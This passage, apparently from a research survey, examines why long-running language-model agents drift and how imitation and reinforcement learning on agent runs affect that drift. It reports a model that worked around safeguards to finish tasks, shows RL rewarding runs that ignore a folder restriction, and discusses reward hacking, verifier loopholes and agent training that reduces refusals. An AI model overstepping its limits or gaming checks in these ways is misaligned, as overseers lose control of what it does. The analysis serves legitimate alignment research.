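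The inference may also be wrong even as a prediction, because the model's own actions aren't the kind of evidence it learned from. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. After picking a box at random, it treats its own choice as if it were the expert's and assigns probability one to the prize being in that box, although the correct probability is still one half.

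Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. If someone who knows θ chose the action, the right calculation is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a).

If the model chose the action without knowing θ, the calculation should be

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a).

Writing do(a) means that the action was the model's own intervention. The factor P(a | θ) disappears because the action is not evidence about θ, although its results may be. If the model wrote all ten slips in the earlier example, this calculation leaves the odds of a careful author at 99 to 1 instead of reducing them to about 1 to 10.

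An agent's own mistakes are evidence that the task is hard for it, but the sensible response is to check its work more thoroughly, not to imitate the mistakes. The problem with the boxes also disappears once an observation reveals the hidden fact. A test program soon shows whether an agent guessed the right file, but no program shows whether the record's author is careful.

The two accounts may also describe the same event at different levels. Xie and colleagues' models couldn't infer concepts that were missing from their training. Perhaps pretraining data includes few authors who fail ten times and still make the eleventh attempt as carefully as the first. A model that infers an author from those in its training data would then infer a tired or sloppy one. That inference would be the best its training allowed, but it would fail because the training data lacked the right kind of author.

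In-context learning also lets an agent adapt to a project, so the agent shouldn't ignore the record altogether. If the existing files indent with tabs, the agent should use tabs. But it should run the tests before finishing, even if it has skipped them ten times. The model has to learn which patterns in the record to continue and which to resist, and next-token prediction on web text doesn't directly teach this distinction.

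### An underspecified character

An assistant can hold to its standards only if its training has made them clear. In *the void*, nostalgebraist (2025) argues that training never did this properly. The model has to fill in the character from its training data, which describe assistants inconsistently, according to Ko and Geiping's summary of the essay. A reader commenting on *the void* agrees that the character had a "highly underspecified starting point" and says that what people write about language models filled in part of it.

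On this view, context would have so much influence because the character's traits are mostly undetermined, and ten slips or a thousand steps of debugging are among the few clues to them. This could also explain why the long sessions in Ding and colleagues' tests affected answers about the user much more than answers to "Are you a person?", a question developers probably train models explicitly to answer.

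*Humans Are Voids Too* (Kind, 2025), a reply to the essay, argues that people also resemble voids more than they like to admit. Improvising actors play many characters, and ordinary people change how they speak from one group to another. If Kind is right, an open character isn't enough to explain drift, because most people still keep their professional standards through a long working day.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop a related view in which the assistant is a more definite character. They think a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training selects and refines one of them. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character would respond that way. Training a model to write insecure code for ordinary requests can make it express a wish to harm people, but this doesn't happen if the requests explicitly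 ask for insecure code. In that case, the code is evidence only that the assistant follows instructions.

Marks and colleagues also mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic during a long agent task, playing Pokémon, and that its reasoning seemed to get worse at the same time. They think such emotional language probably appears because the model predicts how a person in the assistant's position would react. Failure on unfamiliar input could explain the worse reasoning, but it less easily explains why the model's behavior resembled human panic. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior their account explains.

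Post-training may not be making the character more definite over time. In a later post, *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, nostalgebraist writes that assistants' personas seem to have become less coherent as models have become more capable. Nostalgebraist calls these observations subjective, but the wide spread among the newest models in Ding and colleagues' test is compatible with them.

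### Remedies that follow from each account

If drift is a failure on unfamiliar input, developers should make the input familiar. They can train models on long agent records, including ones where something went wrong, or keep the context short enough to resemble what the model already handles well. The records' content would matter less than their coverage of the situations agents get into.

If drift is inference from the record, the content of the training records matters most. Training on many records in which mistakes lead to more mistakes would teach the model to continue the pattern. Developers would need records in which a careful agent recovers from errors, or rewards that depend on the quality of the next action regardless of what came before. Ortega and colleagues also show that using different error signals for actions and observations can teach a model to treat its own actions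 as interventions.

A harness can change the evidence in an agent's context without further training by removing failed attempts, restating the assistant's standards, or explaining why an error happened. If an agent used a wrong command because the project's manual was out of date, a note saying so makes the mistake weaker evidence that the author is careless. Adding such a note resembles the change of wording that prevented harm from training on insecure code, though it might work less well within a context.

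Restarting with a fresh context removes both the unfamiliar length and the evidence of past mistakes. It should therefore help on either account, so an improvement doesn't show which one is right. A more informative test would keep the record's length and format and replace only the agent's mistakes with correct steps, as the experiment with planted sums did for arithmetic.

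## Training on recorded agent runs

If the inference account is right and models infer an author from the record, training on recorded runs could teach them good or bad habits. Developers have to choose which runs to keep and which tokens in those runs the model should learn to produce.

### From a run to a training document

Collecting runs requires tasks whose results can be checked automatically. For programming, developers usually take a pull request, restore the project to its state before the change, and let an existing model work on the problem. The harness records every action and result, and tests show whether the final code works. *SWE-Universe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to build 807,693 such tasks from GitHub projects. For each task, the agent had to write a test script that failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. Another check rejected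 scripts that searched the source code for the expected text instead of running the program.

The recorded run becomes one long sequence of tokens x_1, x_2, and so on. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −Σ_t m_t log p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_(t-1)),

where m_t is 1 if the model should learn to produce token t and 0 if not. In supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates examples, developers usually set m_t to 0 for instructions and tool outputs. This is called masking. In the billing example, the model would learn to produce the commands in lines 4, 6 and 8, but not the error message in line 5 or the path in line 7. It still reads those two lines, because they are part of the context for the later commands. If each step adds 500 tokens and the model wrote 100 of them, only a fifth of the record counts toward L.

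Masking tool results makes sense because programs supply them in real use, and an agent should wait for a test result rather than make one up. Some developers don't mask them in mid-training. *SWE-Universe* leaves them unmasked to teach the model what commands return as well as which commands to issue. *daVinci-Dev* also trains on every token in mid-training and masks user and tool text only in fine-tuning.

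### Which runs to keep

Many developers keep only successful runs. *daVinci-Dev* also uses failed runs in mid-training, where they make up about 55,500 of its 74,000 runs, but it repeats each successful run three times. It fine-tunes only on successful runs. Failed runs contain the error messages and second attempts that finished work leaves out, but they could also teach a model to continue failing. None of the paper's experiments removes only the failed runs, so their effect is unknown.

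A successful run can also contain mistakes. The *KAT-Coder Technical Report* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes masking only the tool calls that failed. The failed call and its error message stay in the context, so the model trains on the correction but not on the mistake. This is close to the approach that follows from the inference account, but the report doesn't compare results with and without the extra masking.

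Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, tested other ways of choosing runs, mostly by training an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 10,000 runs at a time. Dropping runs of fewer than five turns improved the results. Longer runs contain more tokens, so the researchers compared two sets of about 145 million tokens each, one with only the longer runs and one chosen at random. Training on the longer runs still gave scores 3.5 points higher on average over three benchmarks. Imitating GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable source model, gave worse results than imitating GLM-4.7, an open model.

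Training on 100,000 runs instead of about 32,000 brought no clear further improvement when the extra runs repeated existing tasks, but scores kept rising when the researchers added reworded tasks.

### Rebuilt pull requests and real runs

*daVinci-Dev* used both reconstructed and real runs, so its results can be used to compare them. The reconstructed part has 68.6 billion tokens from about 10 million pull requests, with 41.9 billion from Python projects and 26.7 billion from the 10,000 most popular GitHub projects in any language. Each edit in the Python samples is a search-and-replace operation, which many agents use to change files. Nobody ran the code, so the samples don't include test results after an edit. The researchers discarded samples above 32K tokens, and the average sample has only about 7,000.

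The real runs total 3.1 billion tokens, or 4.5 billion with the repeated successes. GLM-4.6, another open model, attempted each task up to four times with working tests.

The researchers measured the effect on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects in which an agent's changes must pass the project's tests. Trained on all the data, the model with 32 billion weights solved 56.1 percent of the problems and the 72-billion-weight model solved 58.5 percent. Both started from Qwen2.5, an older general model, so the differences between training mixtures are more informative than the absolute scores.

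| Mid-training data | Fine-tuned on successful runs | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real runs | No | 43.7 | 47.1 |
| Real runs and Python pull requests | No | 49.9 | 54.8 |
| None | Yes | 53.0 | 56.6 |
| Python pull requests | Yes | 52.9 | 56.5 |
| Real runs and Python pull requests | Yes | 53.6 | 57.8 |
| All pull requests | Yes | 54.1 | 58.2 |
| Real runs and all pull requests | Yes | 56.1 | 58.5 |

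Without fine-tuning, adding Python pull requests to the real runs raised the scores by 6 and 8 points, so the reconstructions taught the models something useful. Most of this advantage disappeared after fine-tuning on successful runs. Python pull requests alone then did not improve on skipping mid-training, and the full 73-billion-token mixture added 3.1 points for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one. One point is five problems, so the smallest differences mean little.

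The paper concludes that the scale and diversity of the pull requests matter most. But the table suggests that real runs improve the models more per token, since the fine-tuning set has only 0.7 billion tokens, repeated for five training passes. Pull requests seem most valuable when good runs are scarce. With a smaller public fine-tuning set of 0.11 billion tokens, mid-training on pull requests raised the 72B model's score from 38.0 to 46.4 percent.

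### More runs and more harnesses

*SWE-Universe* uses far more real runs. Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, worked on the tasks in five harnesses, including Claude Code and OpenHands. After filtering, 500,000 successful runs remained, totaling 30 billion tokens. The researchers used them to mid-train a smaller Qwen model with 80 billion weights. Over 2,000 training steps, its score rose from 50.3 to over 61 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, and from about 31 to over 46 percent on a version with several programming languages. The paper doesn't compare this model with one trained on the same amount of other code, so part of the gain may come from additional training on code in general.

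A harness determines much of what a record looks like, which is why using several matters. Zhan and colleagues argue that research harnesses produce records that are too tidy, with one continuous session and a small set of tools, so they also collected runs in programming tools used at work, including Claude Code, Cline and Roo Code. These runs involved dozens of tools, more failed or redundant calls, and breaks where the harness had compacted the context or switched from planning to coding.

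The researchers split the records at these breaks and trained on each part separately. Training on the whole record as one sequence would have taught the model to choose actions using text that the original agent could no longer read. KAT-Coder solved 73.4 percent of SWE-Bench Verified in Claude Code after two further training stages, so the score doesn't show how much the more realistic runs contributed.

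### Using the masked tool outputs

When developers mask tool outputs, those outputs affect training only by helping the model predict later, unmasked tokens. Su and colleagues argue that this mostly teaches a model to choose its next tool call, and a run of 50 steps does give the model 49 tool calls to imitate and only one final answer. But attention can connect the final answer directly to any output in the context, so they overstate the problem when they claim that the answer's training signal reaches an early output only through a long chain of steps.

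Their method, Agent Context Compilation, turns runs into the shuffled question-and-answer exercises described earlier. From search runs it takes the web pages the agent opened, from programming runs the files involved in the correct change, and from database runs the complete tables. It adds irrelevant pages to the search examples and irrelevant files to the programming examples. The model is trained to produce only the reasoning and the answer, so every token it learns to produce belongs to a task that uses the whole collection. The examples range from 2K to 128K tokens.

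DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote the reasoning, could solve only about 10 percent of the programming problems from the collected files. For problems from these files, the researchers gave it the correct change and had it write reasoning that led to that change. The model trained on this reasoning may therefore have learned from explanations that would not have produced the solution.

The table gives scores on MRCR (the test with near-identical requests) and GraphWalks, where a model must follow connections through a long list.

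| Training data | MRCR | GraphWalks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3 model) | 50.2 | 69.9 |
| Search runs with ordinary masking | 42.2 | 57.9 |
| Search runs, rearranged | 58.3 | 44.8 |
| Programming runs, rearranged | 54.8 | 50.7 |
| Database runs, rearranged | 56.4 | 75.5 |
| All three kinds, rearranged | 68.3 | 77.5 |

Su and colleagues think the second row confirms that masking wastes the tool outputs. But rearranging the same search runs lowered the GraphWalks score even further, so masking can't be the whole explanation. The combined set clearly improved both scores, but it raised scores on ordinary questions about long documents by only 0.3 to 1.5 points. The researchers did not test whether the model became a better agent.

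### Situations missing from the recording

Even with masking and rearranging, imitation is also limited because a recorded run contains only the situations its author reached. Suppose a strong model working on the billing program searches for the test file before trying to run it, so its record contains no "file not found" error. A weaker model trained on this record may still guess the location wrongly and have to handle an error the record doesn't cover. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift, and it is the reason for the compounding-error bound discussed earlier.

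Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured the mismatch on ten programming tasks. They compared runs by an expert model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with runs by two smaller student models trained on the expert's runs. At each turn, they converted the record so far into a list of 4,096 numbers representing its meaning, and calculated the distance between the students' records and the expert's. The distance dipped briefly, rose sharply between turns 10 and 30, and then rose more slowly. Two groups of the expert's runs stayed close together, so the rise wasn't just ordinary variation between runs.

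In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, a post for the data company Scale AI, Lauffer points out that the student with 32 billion weights diverged about as much as the one with 7 billion. Some of the divergence may be harmless, because a student can solve a problem in its own way.

### Runs that an expert finishes

Lauffer and colleagues supply some of the missing situations by having the student start each run and the expert finish it. They call the results on-policy expert corrections, because on-policy data come from the model being trained. The harness switches models at a random turn between 0 and 30. It converts the record to the expert's format but adds no note that another model wrote the first part. In one run, the student failed to find a fault in 29 turns, then the expert found it, wrote a fix and tested it.

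The researchers kept only runs that passed the tests, and masked the student's part so the student learned only from the expert's steps. In DAgger, the older procedure described earlier, the expert gives a single action in each situation, so no test can check what that action leads to. In this method, the expert continues the run to the end, so the tests can check the result.

The table gives the 32B student's scores on SWE-Bench Verified.

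| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2% |
| 3,000 full expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 961 full expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 corrected runs and 2,000 full expert runs | 40.0% |
| Corrected runs without the filter for repetition | 36.4% |
| Corrected runs without masking the student's part | 31.8% |

A mixture of 1,922 runs, half of them corrected, did better than 3,000 full expert runs. Almost all of the gain disappeared when the student also trained on its own part of the corrected runs. This fits the concern that training on mistakes teaches a model to continue them, but masking the student's part made no difference for the 7B student.

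The repetition filter removed runs that took the same action three times in a row or issued at least 20 consecutive file-reading commands. Only 3.6 percent of the runs in the 32B experiment met either condition, and all of those had passed the tests. Leaving them in the training data still lowered the score by 3.6 points, so a run that passes the tests is not necessarily good training material.

If covariate shift were the main problem, corrections should help more when the expert takes over later, after the student has moved further from the expert's usual path. The evidence for this is weak. Students trained on takeovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 solved 31.0, 32.4 and 32.6 percent of problems, a range of only eight problems. Corrections also did little about loops. GPT-5, used as a judge, identified loops as the cause of 58 percent of the original student's failures to submit a solution,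 compared with 54 percent after training on the best mixture and 50 percent after training on ordinary expert runs.

An expert could also pick up the student's bad habits, as some models did when they took over a drifting investment fund. The tests catch these habits only if they make the solution fail. The student changes as it learns, so the recorded openings become outdated. Lauffer and colleagues suggest collecting new corrections in several rounds.

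### How long the training records are

The length of these records limits how much they can prepare a model for long runs. Each average below is the total number of tokens divided by the number of samples.

| Training material | Average length in tokens | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt pull requests in *daVinci-Dev* | 7,000 | 32K |
| Longer runs in Raoof and colleagues' comparison | 15,000 | 32K |
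| Real runs in *daVinci-Dev* | 42,000 | 128K |
| Successful runs in *SWE-Universe* | 60,000 | 256K |

A programming record of 50,000 tokens resembles the training text of a model trained this way, both in length and in its mix of instructions, commands and outputs. The resemblance weakens as records approach 256K tokens, and none of these collections includes a record of half a million tokens. Outside programming, the evidence here is limited to a few thousand search and database runs.

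After this training, the origin of the text is still the least familiar aspect of an agent's input, because nearly all of these runs come from a different model, such as GLM-4.6, Qwen3-Coder or Claude. Corrected runs begin with the student's own text, but for at most the first 30 turns, while runs in the same harness can take up to 80. To learn what to do in the later situations it creates, a model has to train on runs that it continues to the end.

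## Reinforcement learning on the agent's own runs

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained carries out each run itself from beginning to end, so it learns from the situations its own choices lead to. Its only guidance is a score, usually from a program that checks the result when the run ends, and it has to learn from that score without being shown the right action.

### One training step

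On the billing task, a training step might go as follows. The harness restores the project to its faulty state eight times, and the model attempts the repair each time. The attempts differ because of the random choice of tokens. A test program then gives each run a reward of 1 if the invoices come out right and 0 if they don't. The advantage of run i compares its reward R_i with the rewards of the whole group:

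A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R).

Suppose two of the eight runs succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each successful run has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failed run has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

Training then adjusts the weights to reduce

L = −Σ_i A_i Σ_t m_t log p(x_t | x_1, ..., x_(t-1)),

where the inner sum runs over the tokens of run i. This is the loss used for imitation, except that each run now counts in proportion to its advantage. Tokens that the model wrote in successful runs become more probable, and those it wrote in failed runs become less probable. As before, m_t is 0 for tool outputs. The updated model then produces the next batch of runs. This is a simplified form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training agents.

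Every action in a run gets the same advantage. If a successful run began with a wrong guess about the location of the tests, training makes that guess more probable too. Over many runs this largely cancels out, because the guess also occurs in failed runs, and training doesn't change the probability of an action on average if the action has no effect on success. If all eight runs get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the task contributes nothing to that training step.

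### Practice at recovering from one's own mistakes

Imitation trains a model on histories h_t that mostly come from another model's choices. In reinforcement learning, the histories come from π itself and change as π changes. This corresponds to the better of the two bounds in Ross and colleagues' analysis, which depends on the error rate in situations that the program reaches. A model that tends to guess the wrong test location will get the "file not found" error in its own training runs. Training then strengthens whichever response to that error more often leads to correct invoices.

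The reward also doesn't depend on whether an action fits what came before. After ten failed repairs, an eleventh failure may be the most likely continuation of the text, but a run where the agent then succeeds gets a higher reward. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach a model to break a pattern in the run so far.

This works only if the model already recovers sometimes, since training can't strengthen actions that never occur. As the model improves, it also makes fewer mistakes to learn from. In one of the studies below, the average reward on the training tasks rose above 0.99, so the later runs contained few failures.

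### What an agent learned from 72 tasks

In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, including email, payments and a phone. The agent writes short pieces of code that call the apps' functions, then reads the results. One task is to find out from text messages how much the user owes two friends, then pay them. Tests check that the agent made the requested changes, changed nothing else and gave the right answer if the task asked for one.

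The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B on only 24 scenarios with three tasks each. The model made six attempts at each task, with up to 40 exchanges per attempt, and its reward was the share of tests passed. Their method, LOOP, subtracts the mean reward for a task's attempts from each attempt's reward but doesn't divide the result by the standard deviation. Dividing lowered the score by nine points. The researchers suggest that dividing gives too much weight to tasks the model almost always solves or almost always fails.

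The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved. The harder set includes apps that were absent from training.

| Training | Standard test tasks | Harder test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 21.0 |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Imitation of the original model's successful runs | 47.9 | 26.4 |
| Imitation of successful runs, with new runs as the model improved | 58.3 | 32.8 |
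| Reinforcement learning with LOOP | 71.3 | 45.7 |

The ranking fits the idea that a model learns best from its own current runs. The reference solutions were the only training text the model hadn't produced, and training on them gave far worse results than no training. They came from finished code, so they presumably went straight to the answer and gave the model no practice at looking things up or recovering from errors. Differences in how much data the methods use and whether they learn from failures could also explain part of the ranking.

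Chen and colleagues also measured how the agent's behavior changed on a separate set of tasks.

| Behavior | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups of function documentation per run | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Code errors per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 |
| Rate of giving up after a failed call | 0.23 | 0.076 |
| "Assume" and related words per run | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| "Dummy" (a placeholder for missing information) per run | 0.18 | 0.029 |

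In one task, the agent had to remind the user's roommates about unpaid requests. The original model guessed who the roommates were and reminded the wrong people, while the trained model looked them up in the phone app. Similar early guesses caused much of the trouble when instructions arrived in pieces. Using the word "assume" less often doesn't prove that a model assumes less, but the better scores on held-out tasks suggest that its behavior did change. The lower rate of giving up is the most relevant result for long records, because it shows that training changed what the model does after its own errors.

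### Whether a final score is enough

Many developers consider a single score at the end of a long task too little information for a small model, so they add partial credit or expert examples. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) blames the choice of training runs instead. If developers shorten runs, remove the hardest tasks or allow few attempts at each, the model produces few complete runs in which it recovers from errors. If they reuse old runs, the model trains on behavior it no longer shows. (The "drift" in the title is a change in the model during training, not a change caused by its context.)

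The argument about the number of attempts is easy to quantify. If a model solves a task with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts include both a success and a failure is

1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n.

For a task with a 5 percent success rate, the chance of at least one success is 34 percent with eight attempts and 81 percent with 32. Small groups also give noisy results. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is 2.65 and each failure's is −0.38, so one lucky run dominates the update.

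To test the argument, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 90 AppWorld tasks, including the hardest, with 32 attempts at each task in every step. Over 90 steps, this came to 259,200 runs. A run earned a reward only if it passed every test, and the researchers used each run for a single update. A small penalty on the KL divergence from the original model kept the trained model's behavior varied. The score on the standard test tasks rose from 22.8 to 79.5 percent. The table shows how much lower the score was when the researchers changed one part of the training.

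| Change to the training | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Two updates from each batch of runs, half a batch at a time | −17.4 |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | −16.4 |
| No penalty for departing from the original model | −7.0 |
| Hardest tasks removed | −6.0 |
| Less weight on each token in a long run | −5.4 |
| Partial credit for passing some tests | −1.8 |

These results support some of the paper's complaints better than others. Removing hard tasks lowered the score, but each variant was trained only once. Limiting the model to eight attempts per task lowered the score much more, but it also left the model with a quarter as many runs to learn from. The evidence on stale runs is weak. Using two updates per batch makes the second half of the data slightly outdated, but it also doubles the number of updates, and according to the logs the model hardly changed between the two. LOOP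 also made several updates per batch, and it did better than the single-update methods that Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared it with. The complaint about the length of training runs remains untested because none of the variants shortened them.

The quality of the simulation mattered about as much as any of these choices. Similar training stalled at about 47 percent while server faults were silently spoiling runs, and reached 73 to 74 percent after the researchers made the server stable. If a server crash counts as the agent's failure, training discourages actions that may have been right.

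The same approach raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-Bench Verified from 31.3 to 47.9 percent, although no training task came from a project in the test. *Explore More, Drift Less* limits its claim to tasks that a program can check automatically.

### Transfer to other environments

New AppWorld tasks and new software projects still resemble the training tasks. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested larger changes, using four text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), WebShop (a simulated store), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). They started from a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been trained to imitate examples from every environment except Sokoban. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in one environment at a time and tested it in all four. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

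| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

The model improved greatly in the environment it trained in and got worse in all the others. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 17.8 instead of 30.5 for WebShop after ALFWorld training, which would be a larger loss.) Losses were generally smaller after training in environments with longer tasks and more text at each step, but four environments are too few to establish a rule.

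An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence about the amount of text. In half of the training runs, they added irrelevant material to what the agent read, such as a monitor showing a shopping page in a household task. The additions raised the combined score in the other environments by 7 percent after training in ALFWorld, 33 percent after WebShop and 6 percent after Sokoban, though most individual scores stayed below those of the starting model. Practice at ignoring irrelevant material, which is plentiful in an agent's record, apparently carries over to new environments.

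Reasoning before each action also helped. When the researchers trained and tested without it, the ALFWorld-trained model solved only 1 percent of WebShop tasks.

The earlier imitation stage protected some skills during later training but made others more vulnerable. After Sokoban training, the WebShop score fell by 11 percent in the model that had imitated WebShop examples and by 56 percent in one that had skipped the imitation stage. After WebShop training, the Sokoban score fell by 36 percent in the model with the imitation stage, which had included no Sokoban examples, and rose by 2 percent in the one without it. A mid-training mixture of mostly programming runs might therefore make other kinds of agent work more vulnerable to later training.

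Reinforcement learning thus makes an agent's contexts familiar mainly in environments like those it was trained in. The losses might be smaller for larger models, or for models trained in many environments at once, which this study didn't test.

Most training also starts every task with an empty record. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the model on sequences of related tasks, and the model writes itself a hint after each one. In a game with hidden rules, this training raised the model's success rate from 28 to 76 percent on the fourth task, and from 18 to 45 percent on tasks without earlier hints.

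### Training a model to remember its instructions

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused internal use of the model because it sometimes worked around safeguards to finish a task, then restored limited access after adding protections. OpenAI also reports that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts" (a rollout is a run), and that training for this skill produced a model that "remained aligned through longer rollouts."

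The post's claim is too brief to assess. The post doesn't specify whether the training used reinforcement learning or imitation, what data it used, how long the runs were, how the company measured memory and alignment, or how large the improvement was.

Still, this is the most direct claim by a leading developer that training can reduce the loss of instructions over a long run. It doesn't settle why the loss occurs, because both the failure account and the inference account predict that rewarding a model for keeping to its instructions would help. The training may have given the model practice at finding old instructions, or it may have taught the model that the assistant in a long record keeps to its instructions. Better memory also won't always fix the problem, since a model can remember a rule and still break it.

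### Conduct, persona and rare situations

The advantage depends only on the reward, so two runs with the same reward get the same advantage however the agent behaved. Suppose four of the eight billing runs ignore the instruction to stay inside the project folder. Two of them succeed, while the four that obey all fail. The runs that ignored the instruction then have an average advantage of (2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58) / 4 = +0.58, and the others have −0.58. Training makes the agent more likely to ignore the instruction, although nobody deliberately rewarded that. If ignoring it had no effect on success, training would on average not change how often the agent does so.

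Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developer didn't intend. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls it the common failure in this type of training. Better checks help, and AppWorld's tests already penalize unrequested changes, but *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) describes side effects that such checks miss. *RLVP* (2026) recommends combining the reward for the result with penalties for forbidden actions and credit for respecting constraints. This works only when a program can recognize the forbidden action, and finding such constraints automatically is still unsolved.

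Training may change the agent's manner even though a test program doesn't score that either. Ko and Geiping describe an argument that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever its training reinforced most. If so, heavy training on agent tasks would influence the persona an agent shows late in a long run.

Developers can reward a stable persona directly. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model played human users in long dialogues, and a second model scored each reply for consistency. This reduced inconsistency significantly more than imitation or prompting did. The model had no tools to use or task to finish, so the result doesn't show whether an agent could keep its persona without getting worse at its tasks.

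Reinforcement learning on an agent's own runs provides little training signal for handling rare situations. If a situation occurs in one run out of 10,000, the 259,200 runs in *Explore More, Drift Less* would contain about 26 cases. These would be spread over 8,100 groups, so an affected group would usually have only one. That run's advantage would come from a comparison with runs that didn't include the situation, so it would be a poor measure of how well the agent handled it. Other situations never occur in training. Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list several that AppWorld lacks, including scams, impossible or ambiguous requests, temporary failures and steps where the agent should ask the user to confirm.

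### Whether agent training increases or reduces drift

Training on harmless agent tasks can weaken a model's safety behavior. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to use a search tool. In one test condition, this reduced the safety of the models' search queries by up to 68.6 percent. They found a direction in the models' activations that controlled query safety, and training had moved the models steadily toward its harmful end. Penalizing this movement in the reward restored the original safety level without lowering accuracy.

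Imitation can have a similar effect. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on harmless web tasks raised its success rate by 20 percent but lowered its rate of refusing harmful requests by 24 percent. In both studies, training changed the weights, so the models were less safe from the start of a run, which is different from drift during the run.

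Some evidence suggests that training can reduce drift itself. *Point of Order* (2025) trained models by imitation to play particular speakers in simulated public meetings. It measured how accurately each speech could be matched to its speaker, and compared early speeches with late ones. Matching accuracy changed by an average of 0.080 for the trained models and 0.128 for models given only a prompt, and the trained models were steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons. Their later speeches were often easier to match than their early ones. The paper's explanation is that the growing record increasingly resembled the training format. In that case, a longer context made the model's input more familiar, as the failure account would predict.

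The closest evidence on reinforcement learning is that Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering withstood planted errors. Comparisons between newer models, such as those by Menon and colleagues, are harder to interpret because the models differ in many ways besides their agent training. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains a separate agent to correct goal drift instead of retraining the working model, partly because reinforcement learning can overfit to its training environment.

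Menon and colleagues point out that agents' difficulty in pursuing goals over long contexts currently limits the risk from deception and manipulation. Training that reduces goal drift could remove this protection if the agent's goal is a bad one.

None of these studies measured drift in the same model before and after reinforcement learning on agent tasks. A direct test would be to give both versions the same long records and compare their drift.

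## Length of training runs compared with length of use

Reinforcement learning gives a model practice in the situations its own runs reach. One complete training run, from the task to the reward, is called an episode. Long episodes are slow and expensive, so developers have to limit their length. If an agent in use works for much longer than its longest training episode, the late part of its record is again unfamiliar. The two lengths are hard to compare because developers publish few figures and report them in different units.

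### Four measures of length

Tokens measure how much text a run contains, and agent steps count the model's actions. Clock time is how long the run takes, and human time is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. None of these converts reliably into another. An agent that waits overnight for an experiment's result adds perhaps two lines to its record, while a command that prints a large file can add 20,000 tokens in a second.

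When a harness compacts the context, a token limit can refer either to the text the model reads at one time or to all the text in the run. With a context limit of 80,000 tokens and three compactions, an agent can process up to 320,000 tokens in a run without exceeding that limit.

The best-known figure for the length of agents' work is the 50 percent time horizon, which measures human time. METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, records how long skilled professionals take to complete software tasks. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which that chance falls to 50 percent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the horizon isn't how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people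 on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions.

The estimates are also rough. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR has since corrected an error in its calculations, and it warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR's time horizon measures how difficult tasks are. It doesn't directly measure how many tokens, steps or hours a run took, so a long record can come from tasks that METR counts as short. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, although an agent that solved them one after another might fill several context windows. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone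 who knows what has already been tried.

### Published lengths

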